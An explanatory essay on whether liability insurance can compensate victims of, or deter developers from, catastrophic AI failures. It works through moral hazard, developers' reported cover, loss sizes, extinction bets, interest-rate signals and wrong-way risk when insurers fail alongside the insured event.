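# Why insurance against catastrophic AI failure may pay out only when it is not needed

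## What insurance is meant to do about AI harm, and how much of it exists

Insurance is a contract in which one party pays a set price in advance for another's promise to cover a loss that may never happen. Legal scholars and some AI researchers have proposed using it to make the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, pay for the risks they create. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require such cover under rules modeled on those for nuclear power, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Proponents argue that an insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge careless developers more and press them to take care.

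The objection to this concerns tail risks, which are losses that are very unlikely in any one year but very large if they happen. Such a loss might bankrupt the insurers along with the developer, or leave the survivors with little use for money. Insurance would then cover the accidents that a rich developer could have paid for itself, but fail in the catastrophes where the developer needed outside money.

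### How a policy works

Insurers work by pooling risks. Suppose that 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance every year of losing $1 million. A business's expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, which here is $10,000 a year. A single business can't simply budget for that amount, because it will lose either nothing or $1 million. An insurer that covers all 1,000 can, because it should see about ten claims a year. If the losses are unrelated to one another, it should see more than 19 claims in fewer than one year in 200.

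An insurance premium is the expected loss plus a loading for the insurer's costs, its uncertainty and the capital it keeps for bad years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, explains that regulators typically require enough capital to cover a once-in-200-years loss. For the pool above, the insurer needs $19 million to back $1 billion of promises. Roughly $10 million comes from premiums and covers ordinary claims, and the other $9 million is its owners' money, held in case claims are higher. That is a small sum for that much cover, but it is enough only if the claims are unrelated, and the rule requires no extra capital for a year worse than the one in 200.

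The policyholder usually bears the first part of a loss, called the retention, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. With a retention of $10 million and a limit of $300 million, a $200 million loss costs the policyholder $10 million and the insurer $190 million. A $5 billion loss costs the insurer $300 million and leaves the policyholder with $4.7 billion. Insurers buy cover from reinsurers, companies that insure insurers, so that they can sell larger policies than their own capital would support. The market's capacity for a kind of risk is the total amount that insurers and reinsurers are willing to stake on it.

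Most proposals for AI insurance involve liability insurance. Unlike a fire policy, which pays the owner of the burned building, liability insurance covers compensation that the policyholder owes to people it has harmed, under a judgment or settlement. The insurer typically pays the policyholder's legal fees as well. Possible buyers include both developers and deployers, the businesses that use a developer's model in their own products or operations, since both can face such claims. In either case, the insurer's duty to pay depends on liability law, so if nobody is legally responsible for a harm, the victim has no claim for the policy to cover.

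### Compensating victims and deterring carelessness

Liability insurance is meant to compensate victims and deter carelessness, and a policy can do one without the other. Someone who wins a judgment against a bankrupt company collects little, but an insurer will pay the judgment up to the policy's limit. It is less obvious that insurance deters carelessness, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard, and Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that it grows with the limit.

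Insurers can counter moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, monitoring its behaviour, making safety practices a condition of cover, and refusing claims from those who broke the terms. They can also charge a risk-sensitive premium, which falls when the policyholder becomes safer. Insurance reduces harm on balance only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard. According to Trout, that can happen only where companies had too little reason to be careful before they were insured.

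The standard example of such a company is a judgment-proof one, which cannot pay all the damages it causes and so is not deterred by the part it cannot pay. Suppose a firm has $10 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, so a safety measure that removed the danger for $400,000 a year would be worth buying if the firm counted all the harm. But the firm would not buy it, because it can lose at most $10 million, and avoiding a 1% chance of that loss is worth only $100,000 a year to it.

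If the firm must carry $100 million of cover, its premium tracks the risk, and the insurer can pay, then the safety measure lowers the firm's premium. Ignoring the insurer's loading, the premium is about $1 million a year without the measure and close to nothing with it. The firm buys the measure to save the difference.

This remedy depends on the insurer being able to pay more than the firm could. If this insurer could pay only $20 million before going bankrupt, it would expect to lose $200,000 a year and could base its premium on that. The measure would then save the firm $300,000, including the $100,000 it already had at stake, but cost $400,000, so the firm would again go without it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) treats risks that no insurer could cover, including existential ones, as an extreme form of this judgment-proof problem.

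An unpaid claim therefore affects compensation and deterrence differently. Compensation fails if the money is missing after the accident or cannot buy anything. Deterrence works before the accident, through the premium and the inspections, and a developer pays the same premium this year whether or not a catastrophe follows. Deterrence can therefore work even if the insurer never pays a claim, as long as the insurer expects to pay or someone with the power to set the premium sets it as if the insurer would pay.

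### The cover that developers have

The best-documented policy is OpenAI's, though outsiders know of it only second-hand. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Insurance Journal (2025), relaying the report, said that another person put the figure significantly lower, and that all the sources agreed it fell far short of the potential losses from multibillion-dollar lawsuits. CSIS still used the $300 million figure in 2026, and put the apparent limit on cover for developers in the low hundreds of millions. But a single large corporation can buy billions of dollars of cover in older lines such as property or marine cargo.

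For companies downstream of the developers, specialist insurers offer AI policies with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Some ordinary business policies would also pay for an AI loss because they do not mention AI, though many insurers have received permission to exclude such losses.

Contracts help determine whose insurance policy a claim falls on. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, cap what the company owes a customer at the previous twelve months' fees, except for intellectual property claims. A deployer with a $50 million policy may therefore have to bear a loss that originated in the developer's model. Contracts can also shift losses to the developer. Anthropic has disclosed uncapped indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses), as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

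An ordinary commercial dispute, far short of a catastrophe, has already produced a loss larger than any of these limits. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported limit, to settle a copyright case. CSIS says the money came from the company's balance sheet. Sellers writes more cautiously that insurance did not fully pay, so insurers may have contributed. On either account, Anthropic paid at least part of the settlement itself.

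The newest evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic made public on October 26, 2026, a document companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers may also lack the expertise, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also warns that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies use these passages to list whatever might go wrong, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely any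 of it is. They are better evidence about cover, because Anthropic knows the terms of its own policies.

Anthropic also has far more money than its insurance would suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, counts $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times the insurance limit reported for OpenAI. A developer with that much cash is not judgment-proof against a loss of a few billion dollars, because it can pay the victims, and it has its own reasons to avoid having to. But by the same count Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and a disaster that drove away its customers could leave victims and suppliers competing for the same money. OpenAI was considering insuring itself using roughly $60 billion of investors' funds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

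The market may well grow. Trout and colleagues think AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers build shared data, standards and testing. Several of them, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up with a commercial interest in that growth, which makes the limits they concede more credible. A catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. As a rule of thumb, Trout and colleagues regard losses above $50 billion as all but uninsurable in private markets, and they add that no institution can insure against extinction.

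### The argument in steps

Larger limits would not meet the objection by themselves, because the objection turns on what the insurer expects to pay, whatever the policy promises. In full it runs:

1. An insurer prices and polices only the losses it expects to bear.
2. In the largest AI catastrophes the insurer will be insolvent, or its payment will be useless.
3. So the insurer expects to bear little of the loss in those catastrophes.
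4. So the premium barely reflects them.

Therefore insurance gives developers little reason to reduce the largest risks.

This argument doesn't assume that insurers are foolish or dishonest. An insurer with $20 billion of capital that covers a $2 trillion catastrophe can lose only $20 billion, so it takes only 1% of the harm into account. Low policy limits currently have the same effect more directly, since whoever sold OpenAI its policy can lose at most $300 million, however large the disaster. The argument is only that insurance adds little to any other reasons a developer has to avoid a catastrophe, such as dreading it for its own sake or having to answer to a regulator.

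Premise 1 is false if insurers help control risks they don't cover. An insurer that makes a developer fix its security to avoid $100 million claims may also make a catastrophe less likely, without having charged for that risk. Trout and colleagues rely on something like this when they suggest that covering risks correlated with extinction may help to control them. This would work to the extent that small and enormous failures share causes, which is an unsettled empirical question.

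Premise 2 makes two claims, one about how large the catastrophes are and one about who owes the money. If the estimate of private capacity above is right, the premise is false for a $30 billion disaster. It could also be false for much larger disasters if the payer were a government, or investors who had already handed over the cash, instead of an insurance company. Changing the payer would help only in cases where money was still useful.

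The step from premise 2 to premise 3 assumes that the prospect of bankruptcy doesn't much trouble an insurer. But bankruptcy would take everything the insurer has, and its managers may go to great lengths to avoid it. Trout (2026) builds the opposing case on this in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He grants that pooling works poorly for rare and enormous losses, and that insurers currently don't want to cover AI catastrophes. But he argues that once they have serious money at stake, they are strongly motivated to model such risks, monitor policyholders and insist on safeguards, because they have no other way to control the losses. The objector can reply that an insurer loses the same amount whether the catastrophe costs two times its capital or a hundred times. The remaining disagreement is about whether fear of bankruptcy makes insurers careful enough, given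 that this fear does not grow with the harm.

Insurers add a loading to the premium when they are unsure of the risk, and they are very unsure about AI catastrophes, so the premium might be high even where the expected payment is low. A high premium gives a developer a reason to be safer only if the loading shrinks as the developer improves, although Trout points out that even a crude premium will discourage some risky activity if it rises with the scale of deployment. A government could also set the charge itself, based on the harm to the public rather than the insurer's share of it. Such a charge could deter a developer even if nobody could pay the eventual claim.

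## Which losses can be paid, and when payment would matter

The objection is that in the largest AI catastrophes, the insurer will be insolvent or its payment will be useless. Whether this is true depends on the size of the loss. A developer with $200 billion would hardly need insurance for a $500 million accident, but a $300 billion loss would ruin it, and a payout would be useless after human extinction.

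### What developers and insurers could pay

Anthropic is the developer with the best-documented finances. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, a little below Mowshowitz's count. Only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June (Williams, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion more by selling shares in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It therefore has roughly $200 billion, less whatever it has spent since June.

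Investors briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Victims of a disaster could not collect that sum, because a share price reflects the profits investors expect, and a disaster that left Anthropic owing hundreds of billions of dollars would wipe out most of those profits. The same caution applies to OpenAI's $852 billion valuation (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*).

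Insurers measure their resources by surplus, which is what they own beyond what they expect to owe. US property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability, had a combined surplus of $1.30 trillion in mid-2026, according to Verisk's *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026). State regulators reported $1.27 trillion for the end of 2025 in NAIC's *2025 annual property and casualty and title insurance industries analysis report* (2026).

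Reinsurers worldwide had $800 billion in capital by the broker Aon's count (Jimenez-Sanchez, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*, 2026). Gallagher Re, a rival broker, used a narrower count and put the total at $648 billion at the end of 2025 (ProgramBusiness, *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports*, 2026).

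Some of the reinsurance money comes from catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up cash in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. Almost $65.6 billion of these bonds were outstanding at the end of June 2026, and nearly all of those issued in the first half of the year covered property (Artemis, *Catastrophe bond market records that were broken in H1 2026*, 2026). By mid-November, the market's total had grown to more than $66 billion (Evans, *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026*, 2026).

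All this capital already backs other commitments. Verisk estimates that insured losses from natural catastrophes average $171 billion a year worldwide, and insurers plan for losses on that scale. When the 2026 total passed $100 billion, Steve Bowen of the broker Gallagher Re said this was "no longer enough to move the needle" (Willard, 2026, *Insured catastrophe losses surpass $100bn in 2026*).

Trout and colleagues regard losses above $50 billion as all but uninsurable. That threshold is small compared with these sums, at under 4% of the American surplus. Insurers have the money, but they will not stake much of it on a single new risk that they cannot yet model, so the surplus is only the most they could pay.

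### Five sizes of loss

The table takes Anthropic as the developer. A smaller company would run out of money much sooner.

| Size of loss | Could Anthropic pay alone? | Could private insurers pay? | Could anyone use the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | Yes | Yes, though OpenAI's reported limit is only $300 million | Yes |
| $1 billion to $100 billion | Yes, unless other creditors take too much | Up to perhaps $50 billion, with far larger policies than exist now | Yes |
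| $100 billion to $1 trillion | Not above roughly $200 billion | Only by pledging a large share of all their capital | Yes |
| Trillions, with society still functioning | No | No | Yes, if enough people escaped the harm |
| Extinction or permanent loss of human control | No | No | Nobody after extinction; possibly some people after a loss of control |

For losses under $1 billion, "only when it is not needed" fairly describes a rich developer's policy. By Tully's figures, Anthropic's business generated about $3.45 billion of spare cash in the first half of 2026, so two months of that cash would cover a $1 billion accident. But a start-up or hospital that deploys the model may need a $50 million policy to stay in business and pay its victims.

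Losses in the tens of billions of dollars are on the scale of the September 11 attacks, which cost about $56 billion in lives and property in 2026 money, according to figures from Trout and colleagues. Anthropic has enough cash to pay that much. But it has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, by Tully's count, and cannot cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. If Anthropic went bankrupt, those suppliers would compete with the victims for its assets.

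Suppose the victims are owed $100 billion, the suppliers claim the full $441 billion, and they all share the developer's $200 billion in proportion to their claims. The victims get about $37 billion, even though the developer had twice what it owed them. A $50 billion liability policy, which would typically pay only the victims, would raise their total to about $70 billion, with $50 billion from the policy and about $20 billion from the developer's assets. In practice the suppliers would claim less, because they could rent the computers to someone else, and the victims would do better with or without the policy. Even so, a developer's cash balance overstates what its victims could count on, and they can need insurance even when their losses are well below that balance.

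If losses reached hundreds of billions of dollars, victims would need the money, but nobody has promised to pay it. A $300 billion loss would exceed Anthropic's cash and equal 23% of American insurers' surplus. The industry as a whole could survive that, but the firms that sold the policies might not. Liability insurance would also leave much of the harm uncovered. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown. Most of that loss would fall on businesses that only lost trade, and courts seldom award compensation for that alone.

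The COVID-19 pandemic is a benchmark for losses in the trillions. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses for the United States alone, which reflects the value economists place on life and health more than bills people paid. That is nearly eight times the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers. Yet banks, shops and courts kept working, sometimes remotely, and people could spend the relief payments they received from the government. Insurers covering these losses would have run out of money long before payments stopped being useful.

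### How wide the useful range is

Insurance helps victims once the loss exceeds what they can collect from the developer. It compensates them in full if the loss is no more than that amount plus the policy's limit. The range of losses for which insurance is both needed and sufficient is therefore as wide as the limit.

If victims can collect $20 billion from a developer that has $50 billion of cover, the range runs from $20 billion to $70 billion. With $300 million of cover, which OpenAI reportedly has, it would run from $20 billion to $20.3 billion. If the developer is richer, the range is higher but no wider. If victims could collect $200 billion from the company, cover would start to matter only when losses exceeded that amount, and a disaster that large might leave the insurer in trouble too.

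So the claim that insurance pays out only when it is not needed is false for a middle range of losses. That range is very narrow at present, but it could become much wider. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, says that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when weighing a rule's costs and benefits, so $10 billion corresponds to roughly 1,000 deaths.

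Weil's paper on AI liability set the threshold between insurable and uninsurable harm at $1 trillion, a hundred times higher. He calls the right threshold an open question. He would start with a low one and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more coverage, so a developer with a $100 billion policy would have a $100 billion threshold. This has the advantage of testing how much coverage the market will sell, but it would overstate the useful range if the insurer sold a policy it could not honor.

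Insurance still pays something for losses above the range, provided the insurer survives. In a $500 billion disaster, the developer with $20 billion and a $50 billion policy could pay victims 14 cents for every dollar they lost, compared with 4 cents without the policy. Either amount is poor compensation, but victims would badly need the extra money, so "only when it is not needed" is too strong as a description of who gets paid. As the loss grows, insurance pays a smaller fraction of what people need.

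The claim that insurance pays out only when it is not needed is closer to the truth for deterrence, because once the harm has exhausted the developer's money and the policy, neither the developer nor its insurer loses anything more if the harm grows.

### Unpaid claims and useless money

Weil uses one term, "practically non-compensable," for extinction, for disasters that stop the courts from working, and for judgments too large for anyone to collect. The term groups two failures that need different remedies, though the grouping makes sense from a lawyer's point of view because the victims cannot collect in any of these cases.

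A larger payer, such as a government, can replace an insurer that cannot pay, but this does not help if payment would have no value. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, which proposes the government as the insurer of last resort, concedes in a footnote that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too. Its proposal relies on fees that developers pay before any disaster.

A catastrophe that stops the courts from working is an intermediate case. The survivors could use money, and somebody might have it, but no court could order the payment. An arrangement that paid automatically might still help them if the banks were open.

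Payment can also lose its value gradually. Suppose a disaster costs every household in a country $50,000, and the government sends each one $50,000. It has to raise that money from the same households, now or later, so on average they are no better off. Compensation works by moving goods and services from people who escaped the harm to people who did not. If the disaster destroys a tenth of a country's output, the other nine tenths can support a great deal of compensation. If it destroys most of the output everywhere, there is little to move, however large the insured sums.

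Even when only one person dies, a payout cannot reach the person who was harmed. Weil points out that American damages for a death do not count what the life was worth to the person who lost it. They compensate relatives, who can use the money. Extinction would leave no relatives to compensate. A permanent loss of human control over AI could leave people alive and still in need of things that money buys, but a payout would help them only if the AI systems in control respected human property.

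### Betting on the end of the world

A bet on human extinction has the same problem as insurance against it, because nobody would be alive to collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky solved this by having Caplan, who doubts that AI will destroy humanity, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. This lets Yudkowsky use the money before the world ends, if he is right.

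Ignoring any preference for money sooner, Yudkowsky breaks even if he thinks there is a 50% chance of doom, since he then expects to repay half of $200. But the bet is also a loan over almost 13 years, at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank at a lower rate, he would do better to do that, because a bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. Caplan would have no use for his savings after extinction, so he only needs to ask whether 5.5% is a good return in the futures where he survives and Yudkowsky can pay. The stakes are therefore weak evidence of the probability that either man assigns to doom.

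The bet would be hard to scale up. Someone lending $1 billion would want collateral, meaning assets set aside to guarantee repayment. But the believer benefits only by spending the money before the end, and cannot do that while locking up an equal amount. Without collateral, the lender would have to trust a borrower who expects never to have to repay.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has suggested another way around the problem: trading something that would keep its value in a disaster. His refuge tickets would entitle the holder to enter a shelter built and stocked to outlast a catastrophe. People could buy and sell the tickets in ordinary times, and the price would rise as buyers became more worried.

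Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe during the life of the ticket, the shelter would save its occupants half the time, and a buyer values survival at $10 million. The ticket is then worth $5,000 to that buyer. If the shelter would work only one time in ten, the ticket is worth $1,000, even though the danger is the same. This is a serious weakness in using the ticket's price to measure AI risk, because a hostile AI that could kill everyone outside might well be able to get into the shelter. The price would reflect only the catastrophes that a shelter can withstand. The ticket's value also depends on someone honoring it at the door.

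Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish look for the risk in a market that already exists. Their work on AI and interest rates starts from the observation that people have less reason to save if they expect to die before they can spend the savings. When people save less and borrow more, interest rates go up. In a standard economic model the relationship is roughly:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × yearly growth in consumption

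The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. Gamma (γ) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income halves what an extra dollar is worth to them.

With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. Either a 1% yearly chance of extinction or growth of 3% instead of 2% would raise it to 4%, because people have less reason to save if they might not survive or expect to be richer later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in early 2023 to conclude that long-term real rates were too low for investors to be expecting either explosive growth or extinction from AI within 30 years.

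That is some evidence of what investors believed at the time, but it would help an insurer little. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction would be alarming, yet in this model it adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the interest rate, which ordinary economic news could easily hide. The rate also applies to the whole economy, so an insurer cannot use it to tell a careful developer from a reckless one. And investors who foresee disaster profit from betting on higher rates only if others come to agree while there is still time to spend the gains.

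### Payouts in a much richer world

Economic growth, which is also a term in the formula, can make a payout less valuable. If γ is 1 and AI made everyone a hundred times richer, each dollar would be worth a hundredth as much to its recipient. A $1 million payment would then matter about as much as $10,000 does now. Insurers whose investments had grown with the economy could easily pay it, so this future fits "only when it is not needed" better than any catastrophe does.

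Even if the average person in that future were wealthy, $1 million might still buy a home or medical care for an injured person who missed the boom. Adjusting the payment for inflation, as Caplan and Yudkowsky did, would not preserve its importance, because incomes can rise a hundredfold without any rise in prices. The payout limit would have to grow with average incomes instead.

The same problem weakens deterrence. A $10 billion liability is serious for a company with $200 billion but trivial for one with $20 trillion. Developers who expect AI to end in either vast wealth or extinction therefore have little reason to fear a fixed debt that falls due afterward, because either they could easily pay it or nobody would be left to collect it.

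## Wrong-way risk: when the insurer fails with the event it insures

Wrong-way risk is the danger that whoever owes a payment is least able to pay when the payment is largest. A developer can buy cover from a well-funded insurer and still go unpaid if the disaster behind the claim also ruins the insurer. Victims could therefore go unpaid even if total claims were far below the $1.3 trillion that American property and casualty insurers have between them.

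The term "wrong-way risk" comes from banking. When two banks agree on a trade that will run for years, each faces counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other defaults before paying everything it owes. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), part of the international rules on bank capital, divides wrong-way risk into general and specific forms.

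General wrong-way risk arises when moves in the wider market make counterparties more likely to default. A recession, for example, could weaken an insurer and increase what it owes to customers who insured their loans. Specific wrong-way risk comes from the nature of the deal. Suppose a bank pays a company for the right to sell the company's own shares back to it at $100 each. If the share price falls to $10, the company owes the bank $90 a share when it is probably close to failing.

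Regulators expect banks to check for wrong-way risk before they take on a client. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026) cites the collapse of the investment firm Archegos, which cost its banks billions of dollars in 2021, as an example of what weak checks can lead to. A business buying insurance often relies on the insurer's credit rating instead of making this check.

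### Why a credit rating can miss the danger

What a policyholder can expect to collect depends on whether the insurer survives the insured event:

expected recovery = probability of the event × probability that the insurer survives, given the event × amount owed

Suppose an insurer with a 1% chance of defaulting each year sells a $1 billion policy against an event with a 1% chance of happening each year. Assume for now that an insurer in default pays nothing. If the event and the default are unrelated, the insurer has a 99% chance of surviving the event, and the expected recovery is 1% × 99% × $1 billion, or $9.9 million a year. If the event raises the insurer's chance of default to 60%, the insurer has a 40% chance of surviving it, and the expected recovery falls to $4 million a year.

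The insurer's overall chance of default can be the same in both cases. In the wrong-way case, it fails in 60% of the years with the event, which adds 0.6 percentage points to its yearly default probability. If it fails in about 0.4% of other years, the total is still 1%. A rating agency that judged the overall probability perfectly would rate both insurers the same, though the wrong-way policy is worth less than half as much as the other.

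A rating is even less informative about rarer events. If an insurer has a 1% annual chance of default and the event has a 5% annual chance of happening, the insurer can fail in at most a fifth of the years when the event happens. But if the event has only a 0.1% chance, the insurer could fail every time it happened and still have a 1% chance of default. Similarly, an insurer can meet the once-in-200-years capital rule and still be certain to fail in a once-in-1,000-years AI catastrophe.

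Insolvent insurers usually pay part of what they owe. If the failed insurer eventually paid 30 cents on the dollar, the expected recovery in the wrong-way case would rise from $4 million to $5.8 million. But liquidating an insurer can take years, and an injured person or a struggling business may need the money sooner.

### How much of this cover is worth buying

In the standard theory of insurance, a cautious buyer who can get a fair price, meaning a premium equal to the expected payout, insures the whole loss. The economists Neil Doherty and Harris Schlesinger worked out in 1990 what changes if the insurer might not pay. Schlesinger and Schulenburg (1987), in *Risk Aversion and the Purchase of Risky Insurance*, had used essentially the same model. The buyer starts with wealth A, might lose L, insures a share α of that loss, and pays a premium P:

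| What happens | Buyer's final wealth |
|---|---|
| No loss | A − P |
| A loss that the insurer pays | A − P − L + αL |
| A loss that the insurer does not pay | A − P − L |

The premium is P = m × q × αL, where q is the probability that a loss occurs and the insurer pays it. A fair price has m = 1, and a loading raises m above 1.

If the insurer fails to pay, the buyer is worse off than if it had never bought insurance, because it has lost the premium too. Full cover is therefore a mistake even at a fair price. A fully insured buyer has the same wealth whether it suffers no loss or a loss that the insurer pays. Giving up a little cover barely affects the buyer in either case, but the smaller premium leaves it with slightly more money if the insurer fails, which is when it needs money most.

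Suppose a company with $100 million has a 10% chance of losing $80 million, and each halving of its wealth would hurt it equally. At a fair price, it would insure the whole loss with an insurer certain to pay, about 93% of the loss with an insurer that had a 90% chance of paying, and about 73% with one that had a 40% chance. It would still buy a lot of cover from the least reliable insurer because the fair price for full cover would be $3.2 million instead of $8 million.

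An insurer with a good rating is unlikely to offer that discount. If it charged as though it had a 99% chance of paying, full cover would cost $7.92 million. A company that knew the real chance was 40% would then insure only about 13% of its loss. In this example, wrong-way risk reduces demand mainly when the price doesn't reflect it.

More cautious buyers may even want less cover, because they worry most about paying the premium and still bearing the loss. In a numerical example by Schlesinger and Schulenburg, the insurer has a 10% chance of not paying a claim. As buyers become more cautious, the share of the loss they insure rises to about 77% and then falls. They advise against giving the fall too much weight, because it required implausibly cautious buyers and a higher chance of non-payment than they thought realistic. A 10% chance of non-payment could easily be too low for an AI catastrophe,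 but the buyers would still be implausibly cautious.

In *Optimal insurance with counterparty default risk*, Biffis and Millossovich (2011) report that Doherty and Schlesinger also found that buyers do not always reduce their cover steadily as default becomes more likely. In their own model, Biffis and Millossovich let the insurer default when the buyer is already short of money for other reasons. They found that in several cases the best contract leaves small and very large losses with the buyer and mostly insures those in between. Insurers buy catastrophe reinsurance in much the same pattern. So developers' policies may have low limits because well-informed buyers do not want to pay for promises an insurer could not keep, and not necessarily because the market is immature.

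The buyers in these models bear the unpaid loss themselves, so they have a reason to choose a sound insurer. A developer buying liability insurance has less reason to care, because if a catastrophe bankrupts it, the insurer's failure hurts only the victims. A developer legally required to carry $100 billion of cover could therefore save money by choosing the cheapest permitted insurer, even one likely to collapse in a catastrophe. To prevent this, a regulator would have to assess what the insurer would have left after the catastrophe, which a credit rating doesn't show.

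### New York in 1835 and Wall Street in 2008

On the night of December 16, 1835, a fire in lower Manhattan destroyed hundreds of buildings and about $20 million worth of property. The fire bankrupted 23 of the city's 26 fire insurers. They had spread their risk over many buildings, but the buildings stood close together. Any insurer that had lent money against property in the burned district lost on the loans as well.

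A merchant who picked one of the 26 insurers at random had a 12% chance of choosing one that survived. If a fire on this scale had a 1% chance each year, a $10,000 policy against it was worth about $12 a year, ignoring anything the failed insurers paid. A merchant who assumed that the insurer had a 1% chance of default, unrelated to the fire, would have valued the same policy at $99 a year.

The 2008 financial crisis showed that large insurers with good ratings could fail in a similar way. The American insurance group AIG had sold credit default swaps on about $440 billion of debt. Much like an insurer, the seller of a swap compensates the buyer if the debt goes bad. About $58 billion of the debt consisted of securities exposed to subprime mortgages, loans to home buyers with weak credit.

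As the housing market fell, AIG had to give its customers more and more collateral. On September 15, 2008, rating agencies downgraded AIG because its finances were weakening, and the downgrade entitled customers to more collateral. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion, and the government's commitments eventually reached about $182 billion. AIG's customers received what they were owed because the government rescued the company.

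Smaller companies that specialized in insuring bonds had no such rescue. ACA Financial Guaranty had promised to cover losses on about $69 billion of debt with little more than $400 million in capital, so losses of less than 1% would exhaust its capital. Standard & Poor's kept ACA's rating at A until December 2007, then cut it to CCC, close to default, in a single step. In 2008 the investment bank Merrill Lynch accepted $500 million from another bond insurer, XL Capital Assurance, to cancel contracts that Merrill had valued at about $1 billion.

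### How an AI catastrophe could reach the insurer

Claims are the most direct way for an AI catastrophe to bankrupt an insurer. Suppose an insurer with a surplus of $20 billion owes $15 billion in claims after a catastrophe, including those from other policyholders affected by the same fault. The claims alone would leave it with $5 billion. But if the catastrophe also reduces the value of its investments by $6 billion, the insurer fails, even though it could have absorbed either loss alone.

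The size of the investment loss might depend on how much AI-related stock and debt insurers own. American insurers had $9.6 trillion in cash and investments at the end of 2025, according to *U.S. Insurance Industry's Cash and Invested Assets Grow to $9.6 Trillion* (Wong and Vento, 2026). Property and casualty insurers held $3.1 trillion of this, including about $1 trillion in shares. Roughly half of those shares were in affiliated companies, which leaves about $500 billion invested in other businesses.

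Wong and Vento don't report AI companies separately, but the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is a rough guide. *Insurance Themes*, which the asset manager Voya wrote for insurers, estimates that AI-related companies make up about 49% of the index. If the $500 billion has a similar mix, property and casualty insurers own about $245 billion of AI-related shares. If those shares lost half their value, the insurers would lose around $120 billion, or just under a tenth of their combined surplus. The average insurer could bear that loss, but one that also faced large AI claims, or had invested more heavily in AI, might not.

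Debt is another link between insurers and AI. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centers, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies. JPMorgan analysts put the total debt issued by AI companies at around $1.2 trillion, according to the Chicago Fed.

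Officials at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, say hyperscalers are also borrowing through arrangements that don't appear on their balance sheets. These deals increase insurers' exposure to the hyperscalers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers' Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026).

American insurers have also invested in data centers that are still under construction but already have investment-grade ratings. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state regulators, is now examining those ratings. An insurer must hold more capital against a riskier investment, so if the ratings are too generous, insurers are less protected against losses than they appear. Since January 2026 the NAIC has been able to override a rating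 that differs from its own assessment by more than three notches.

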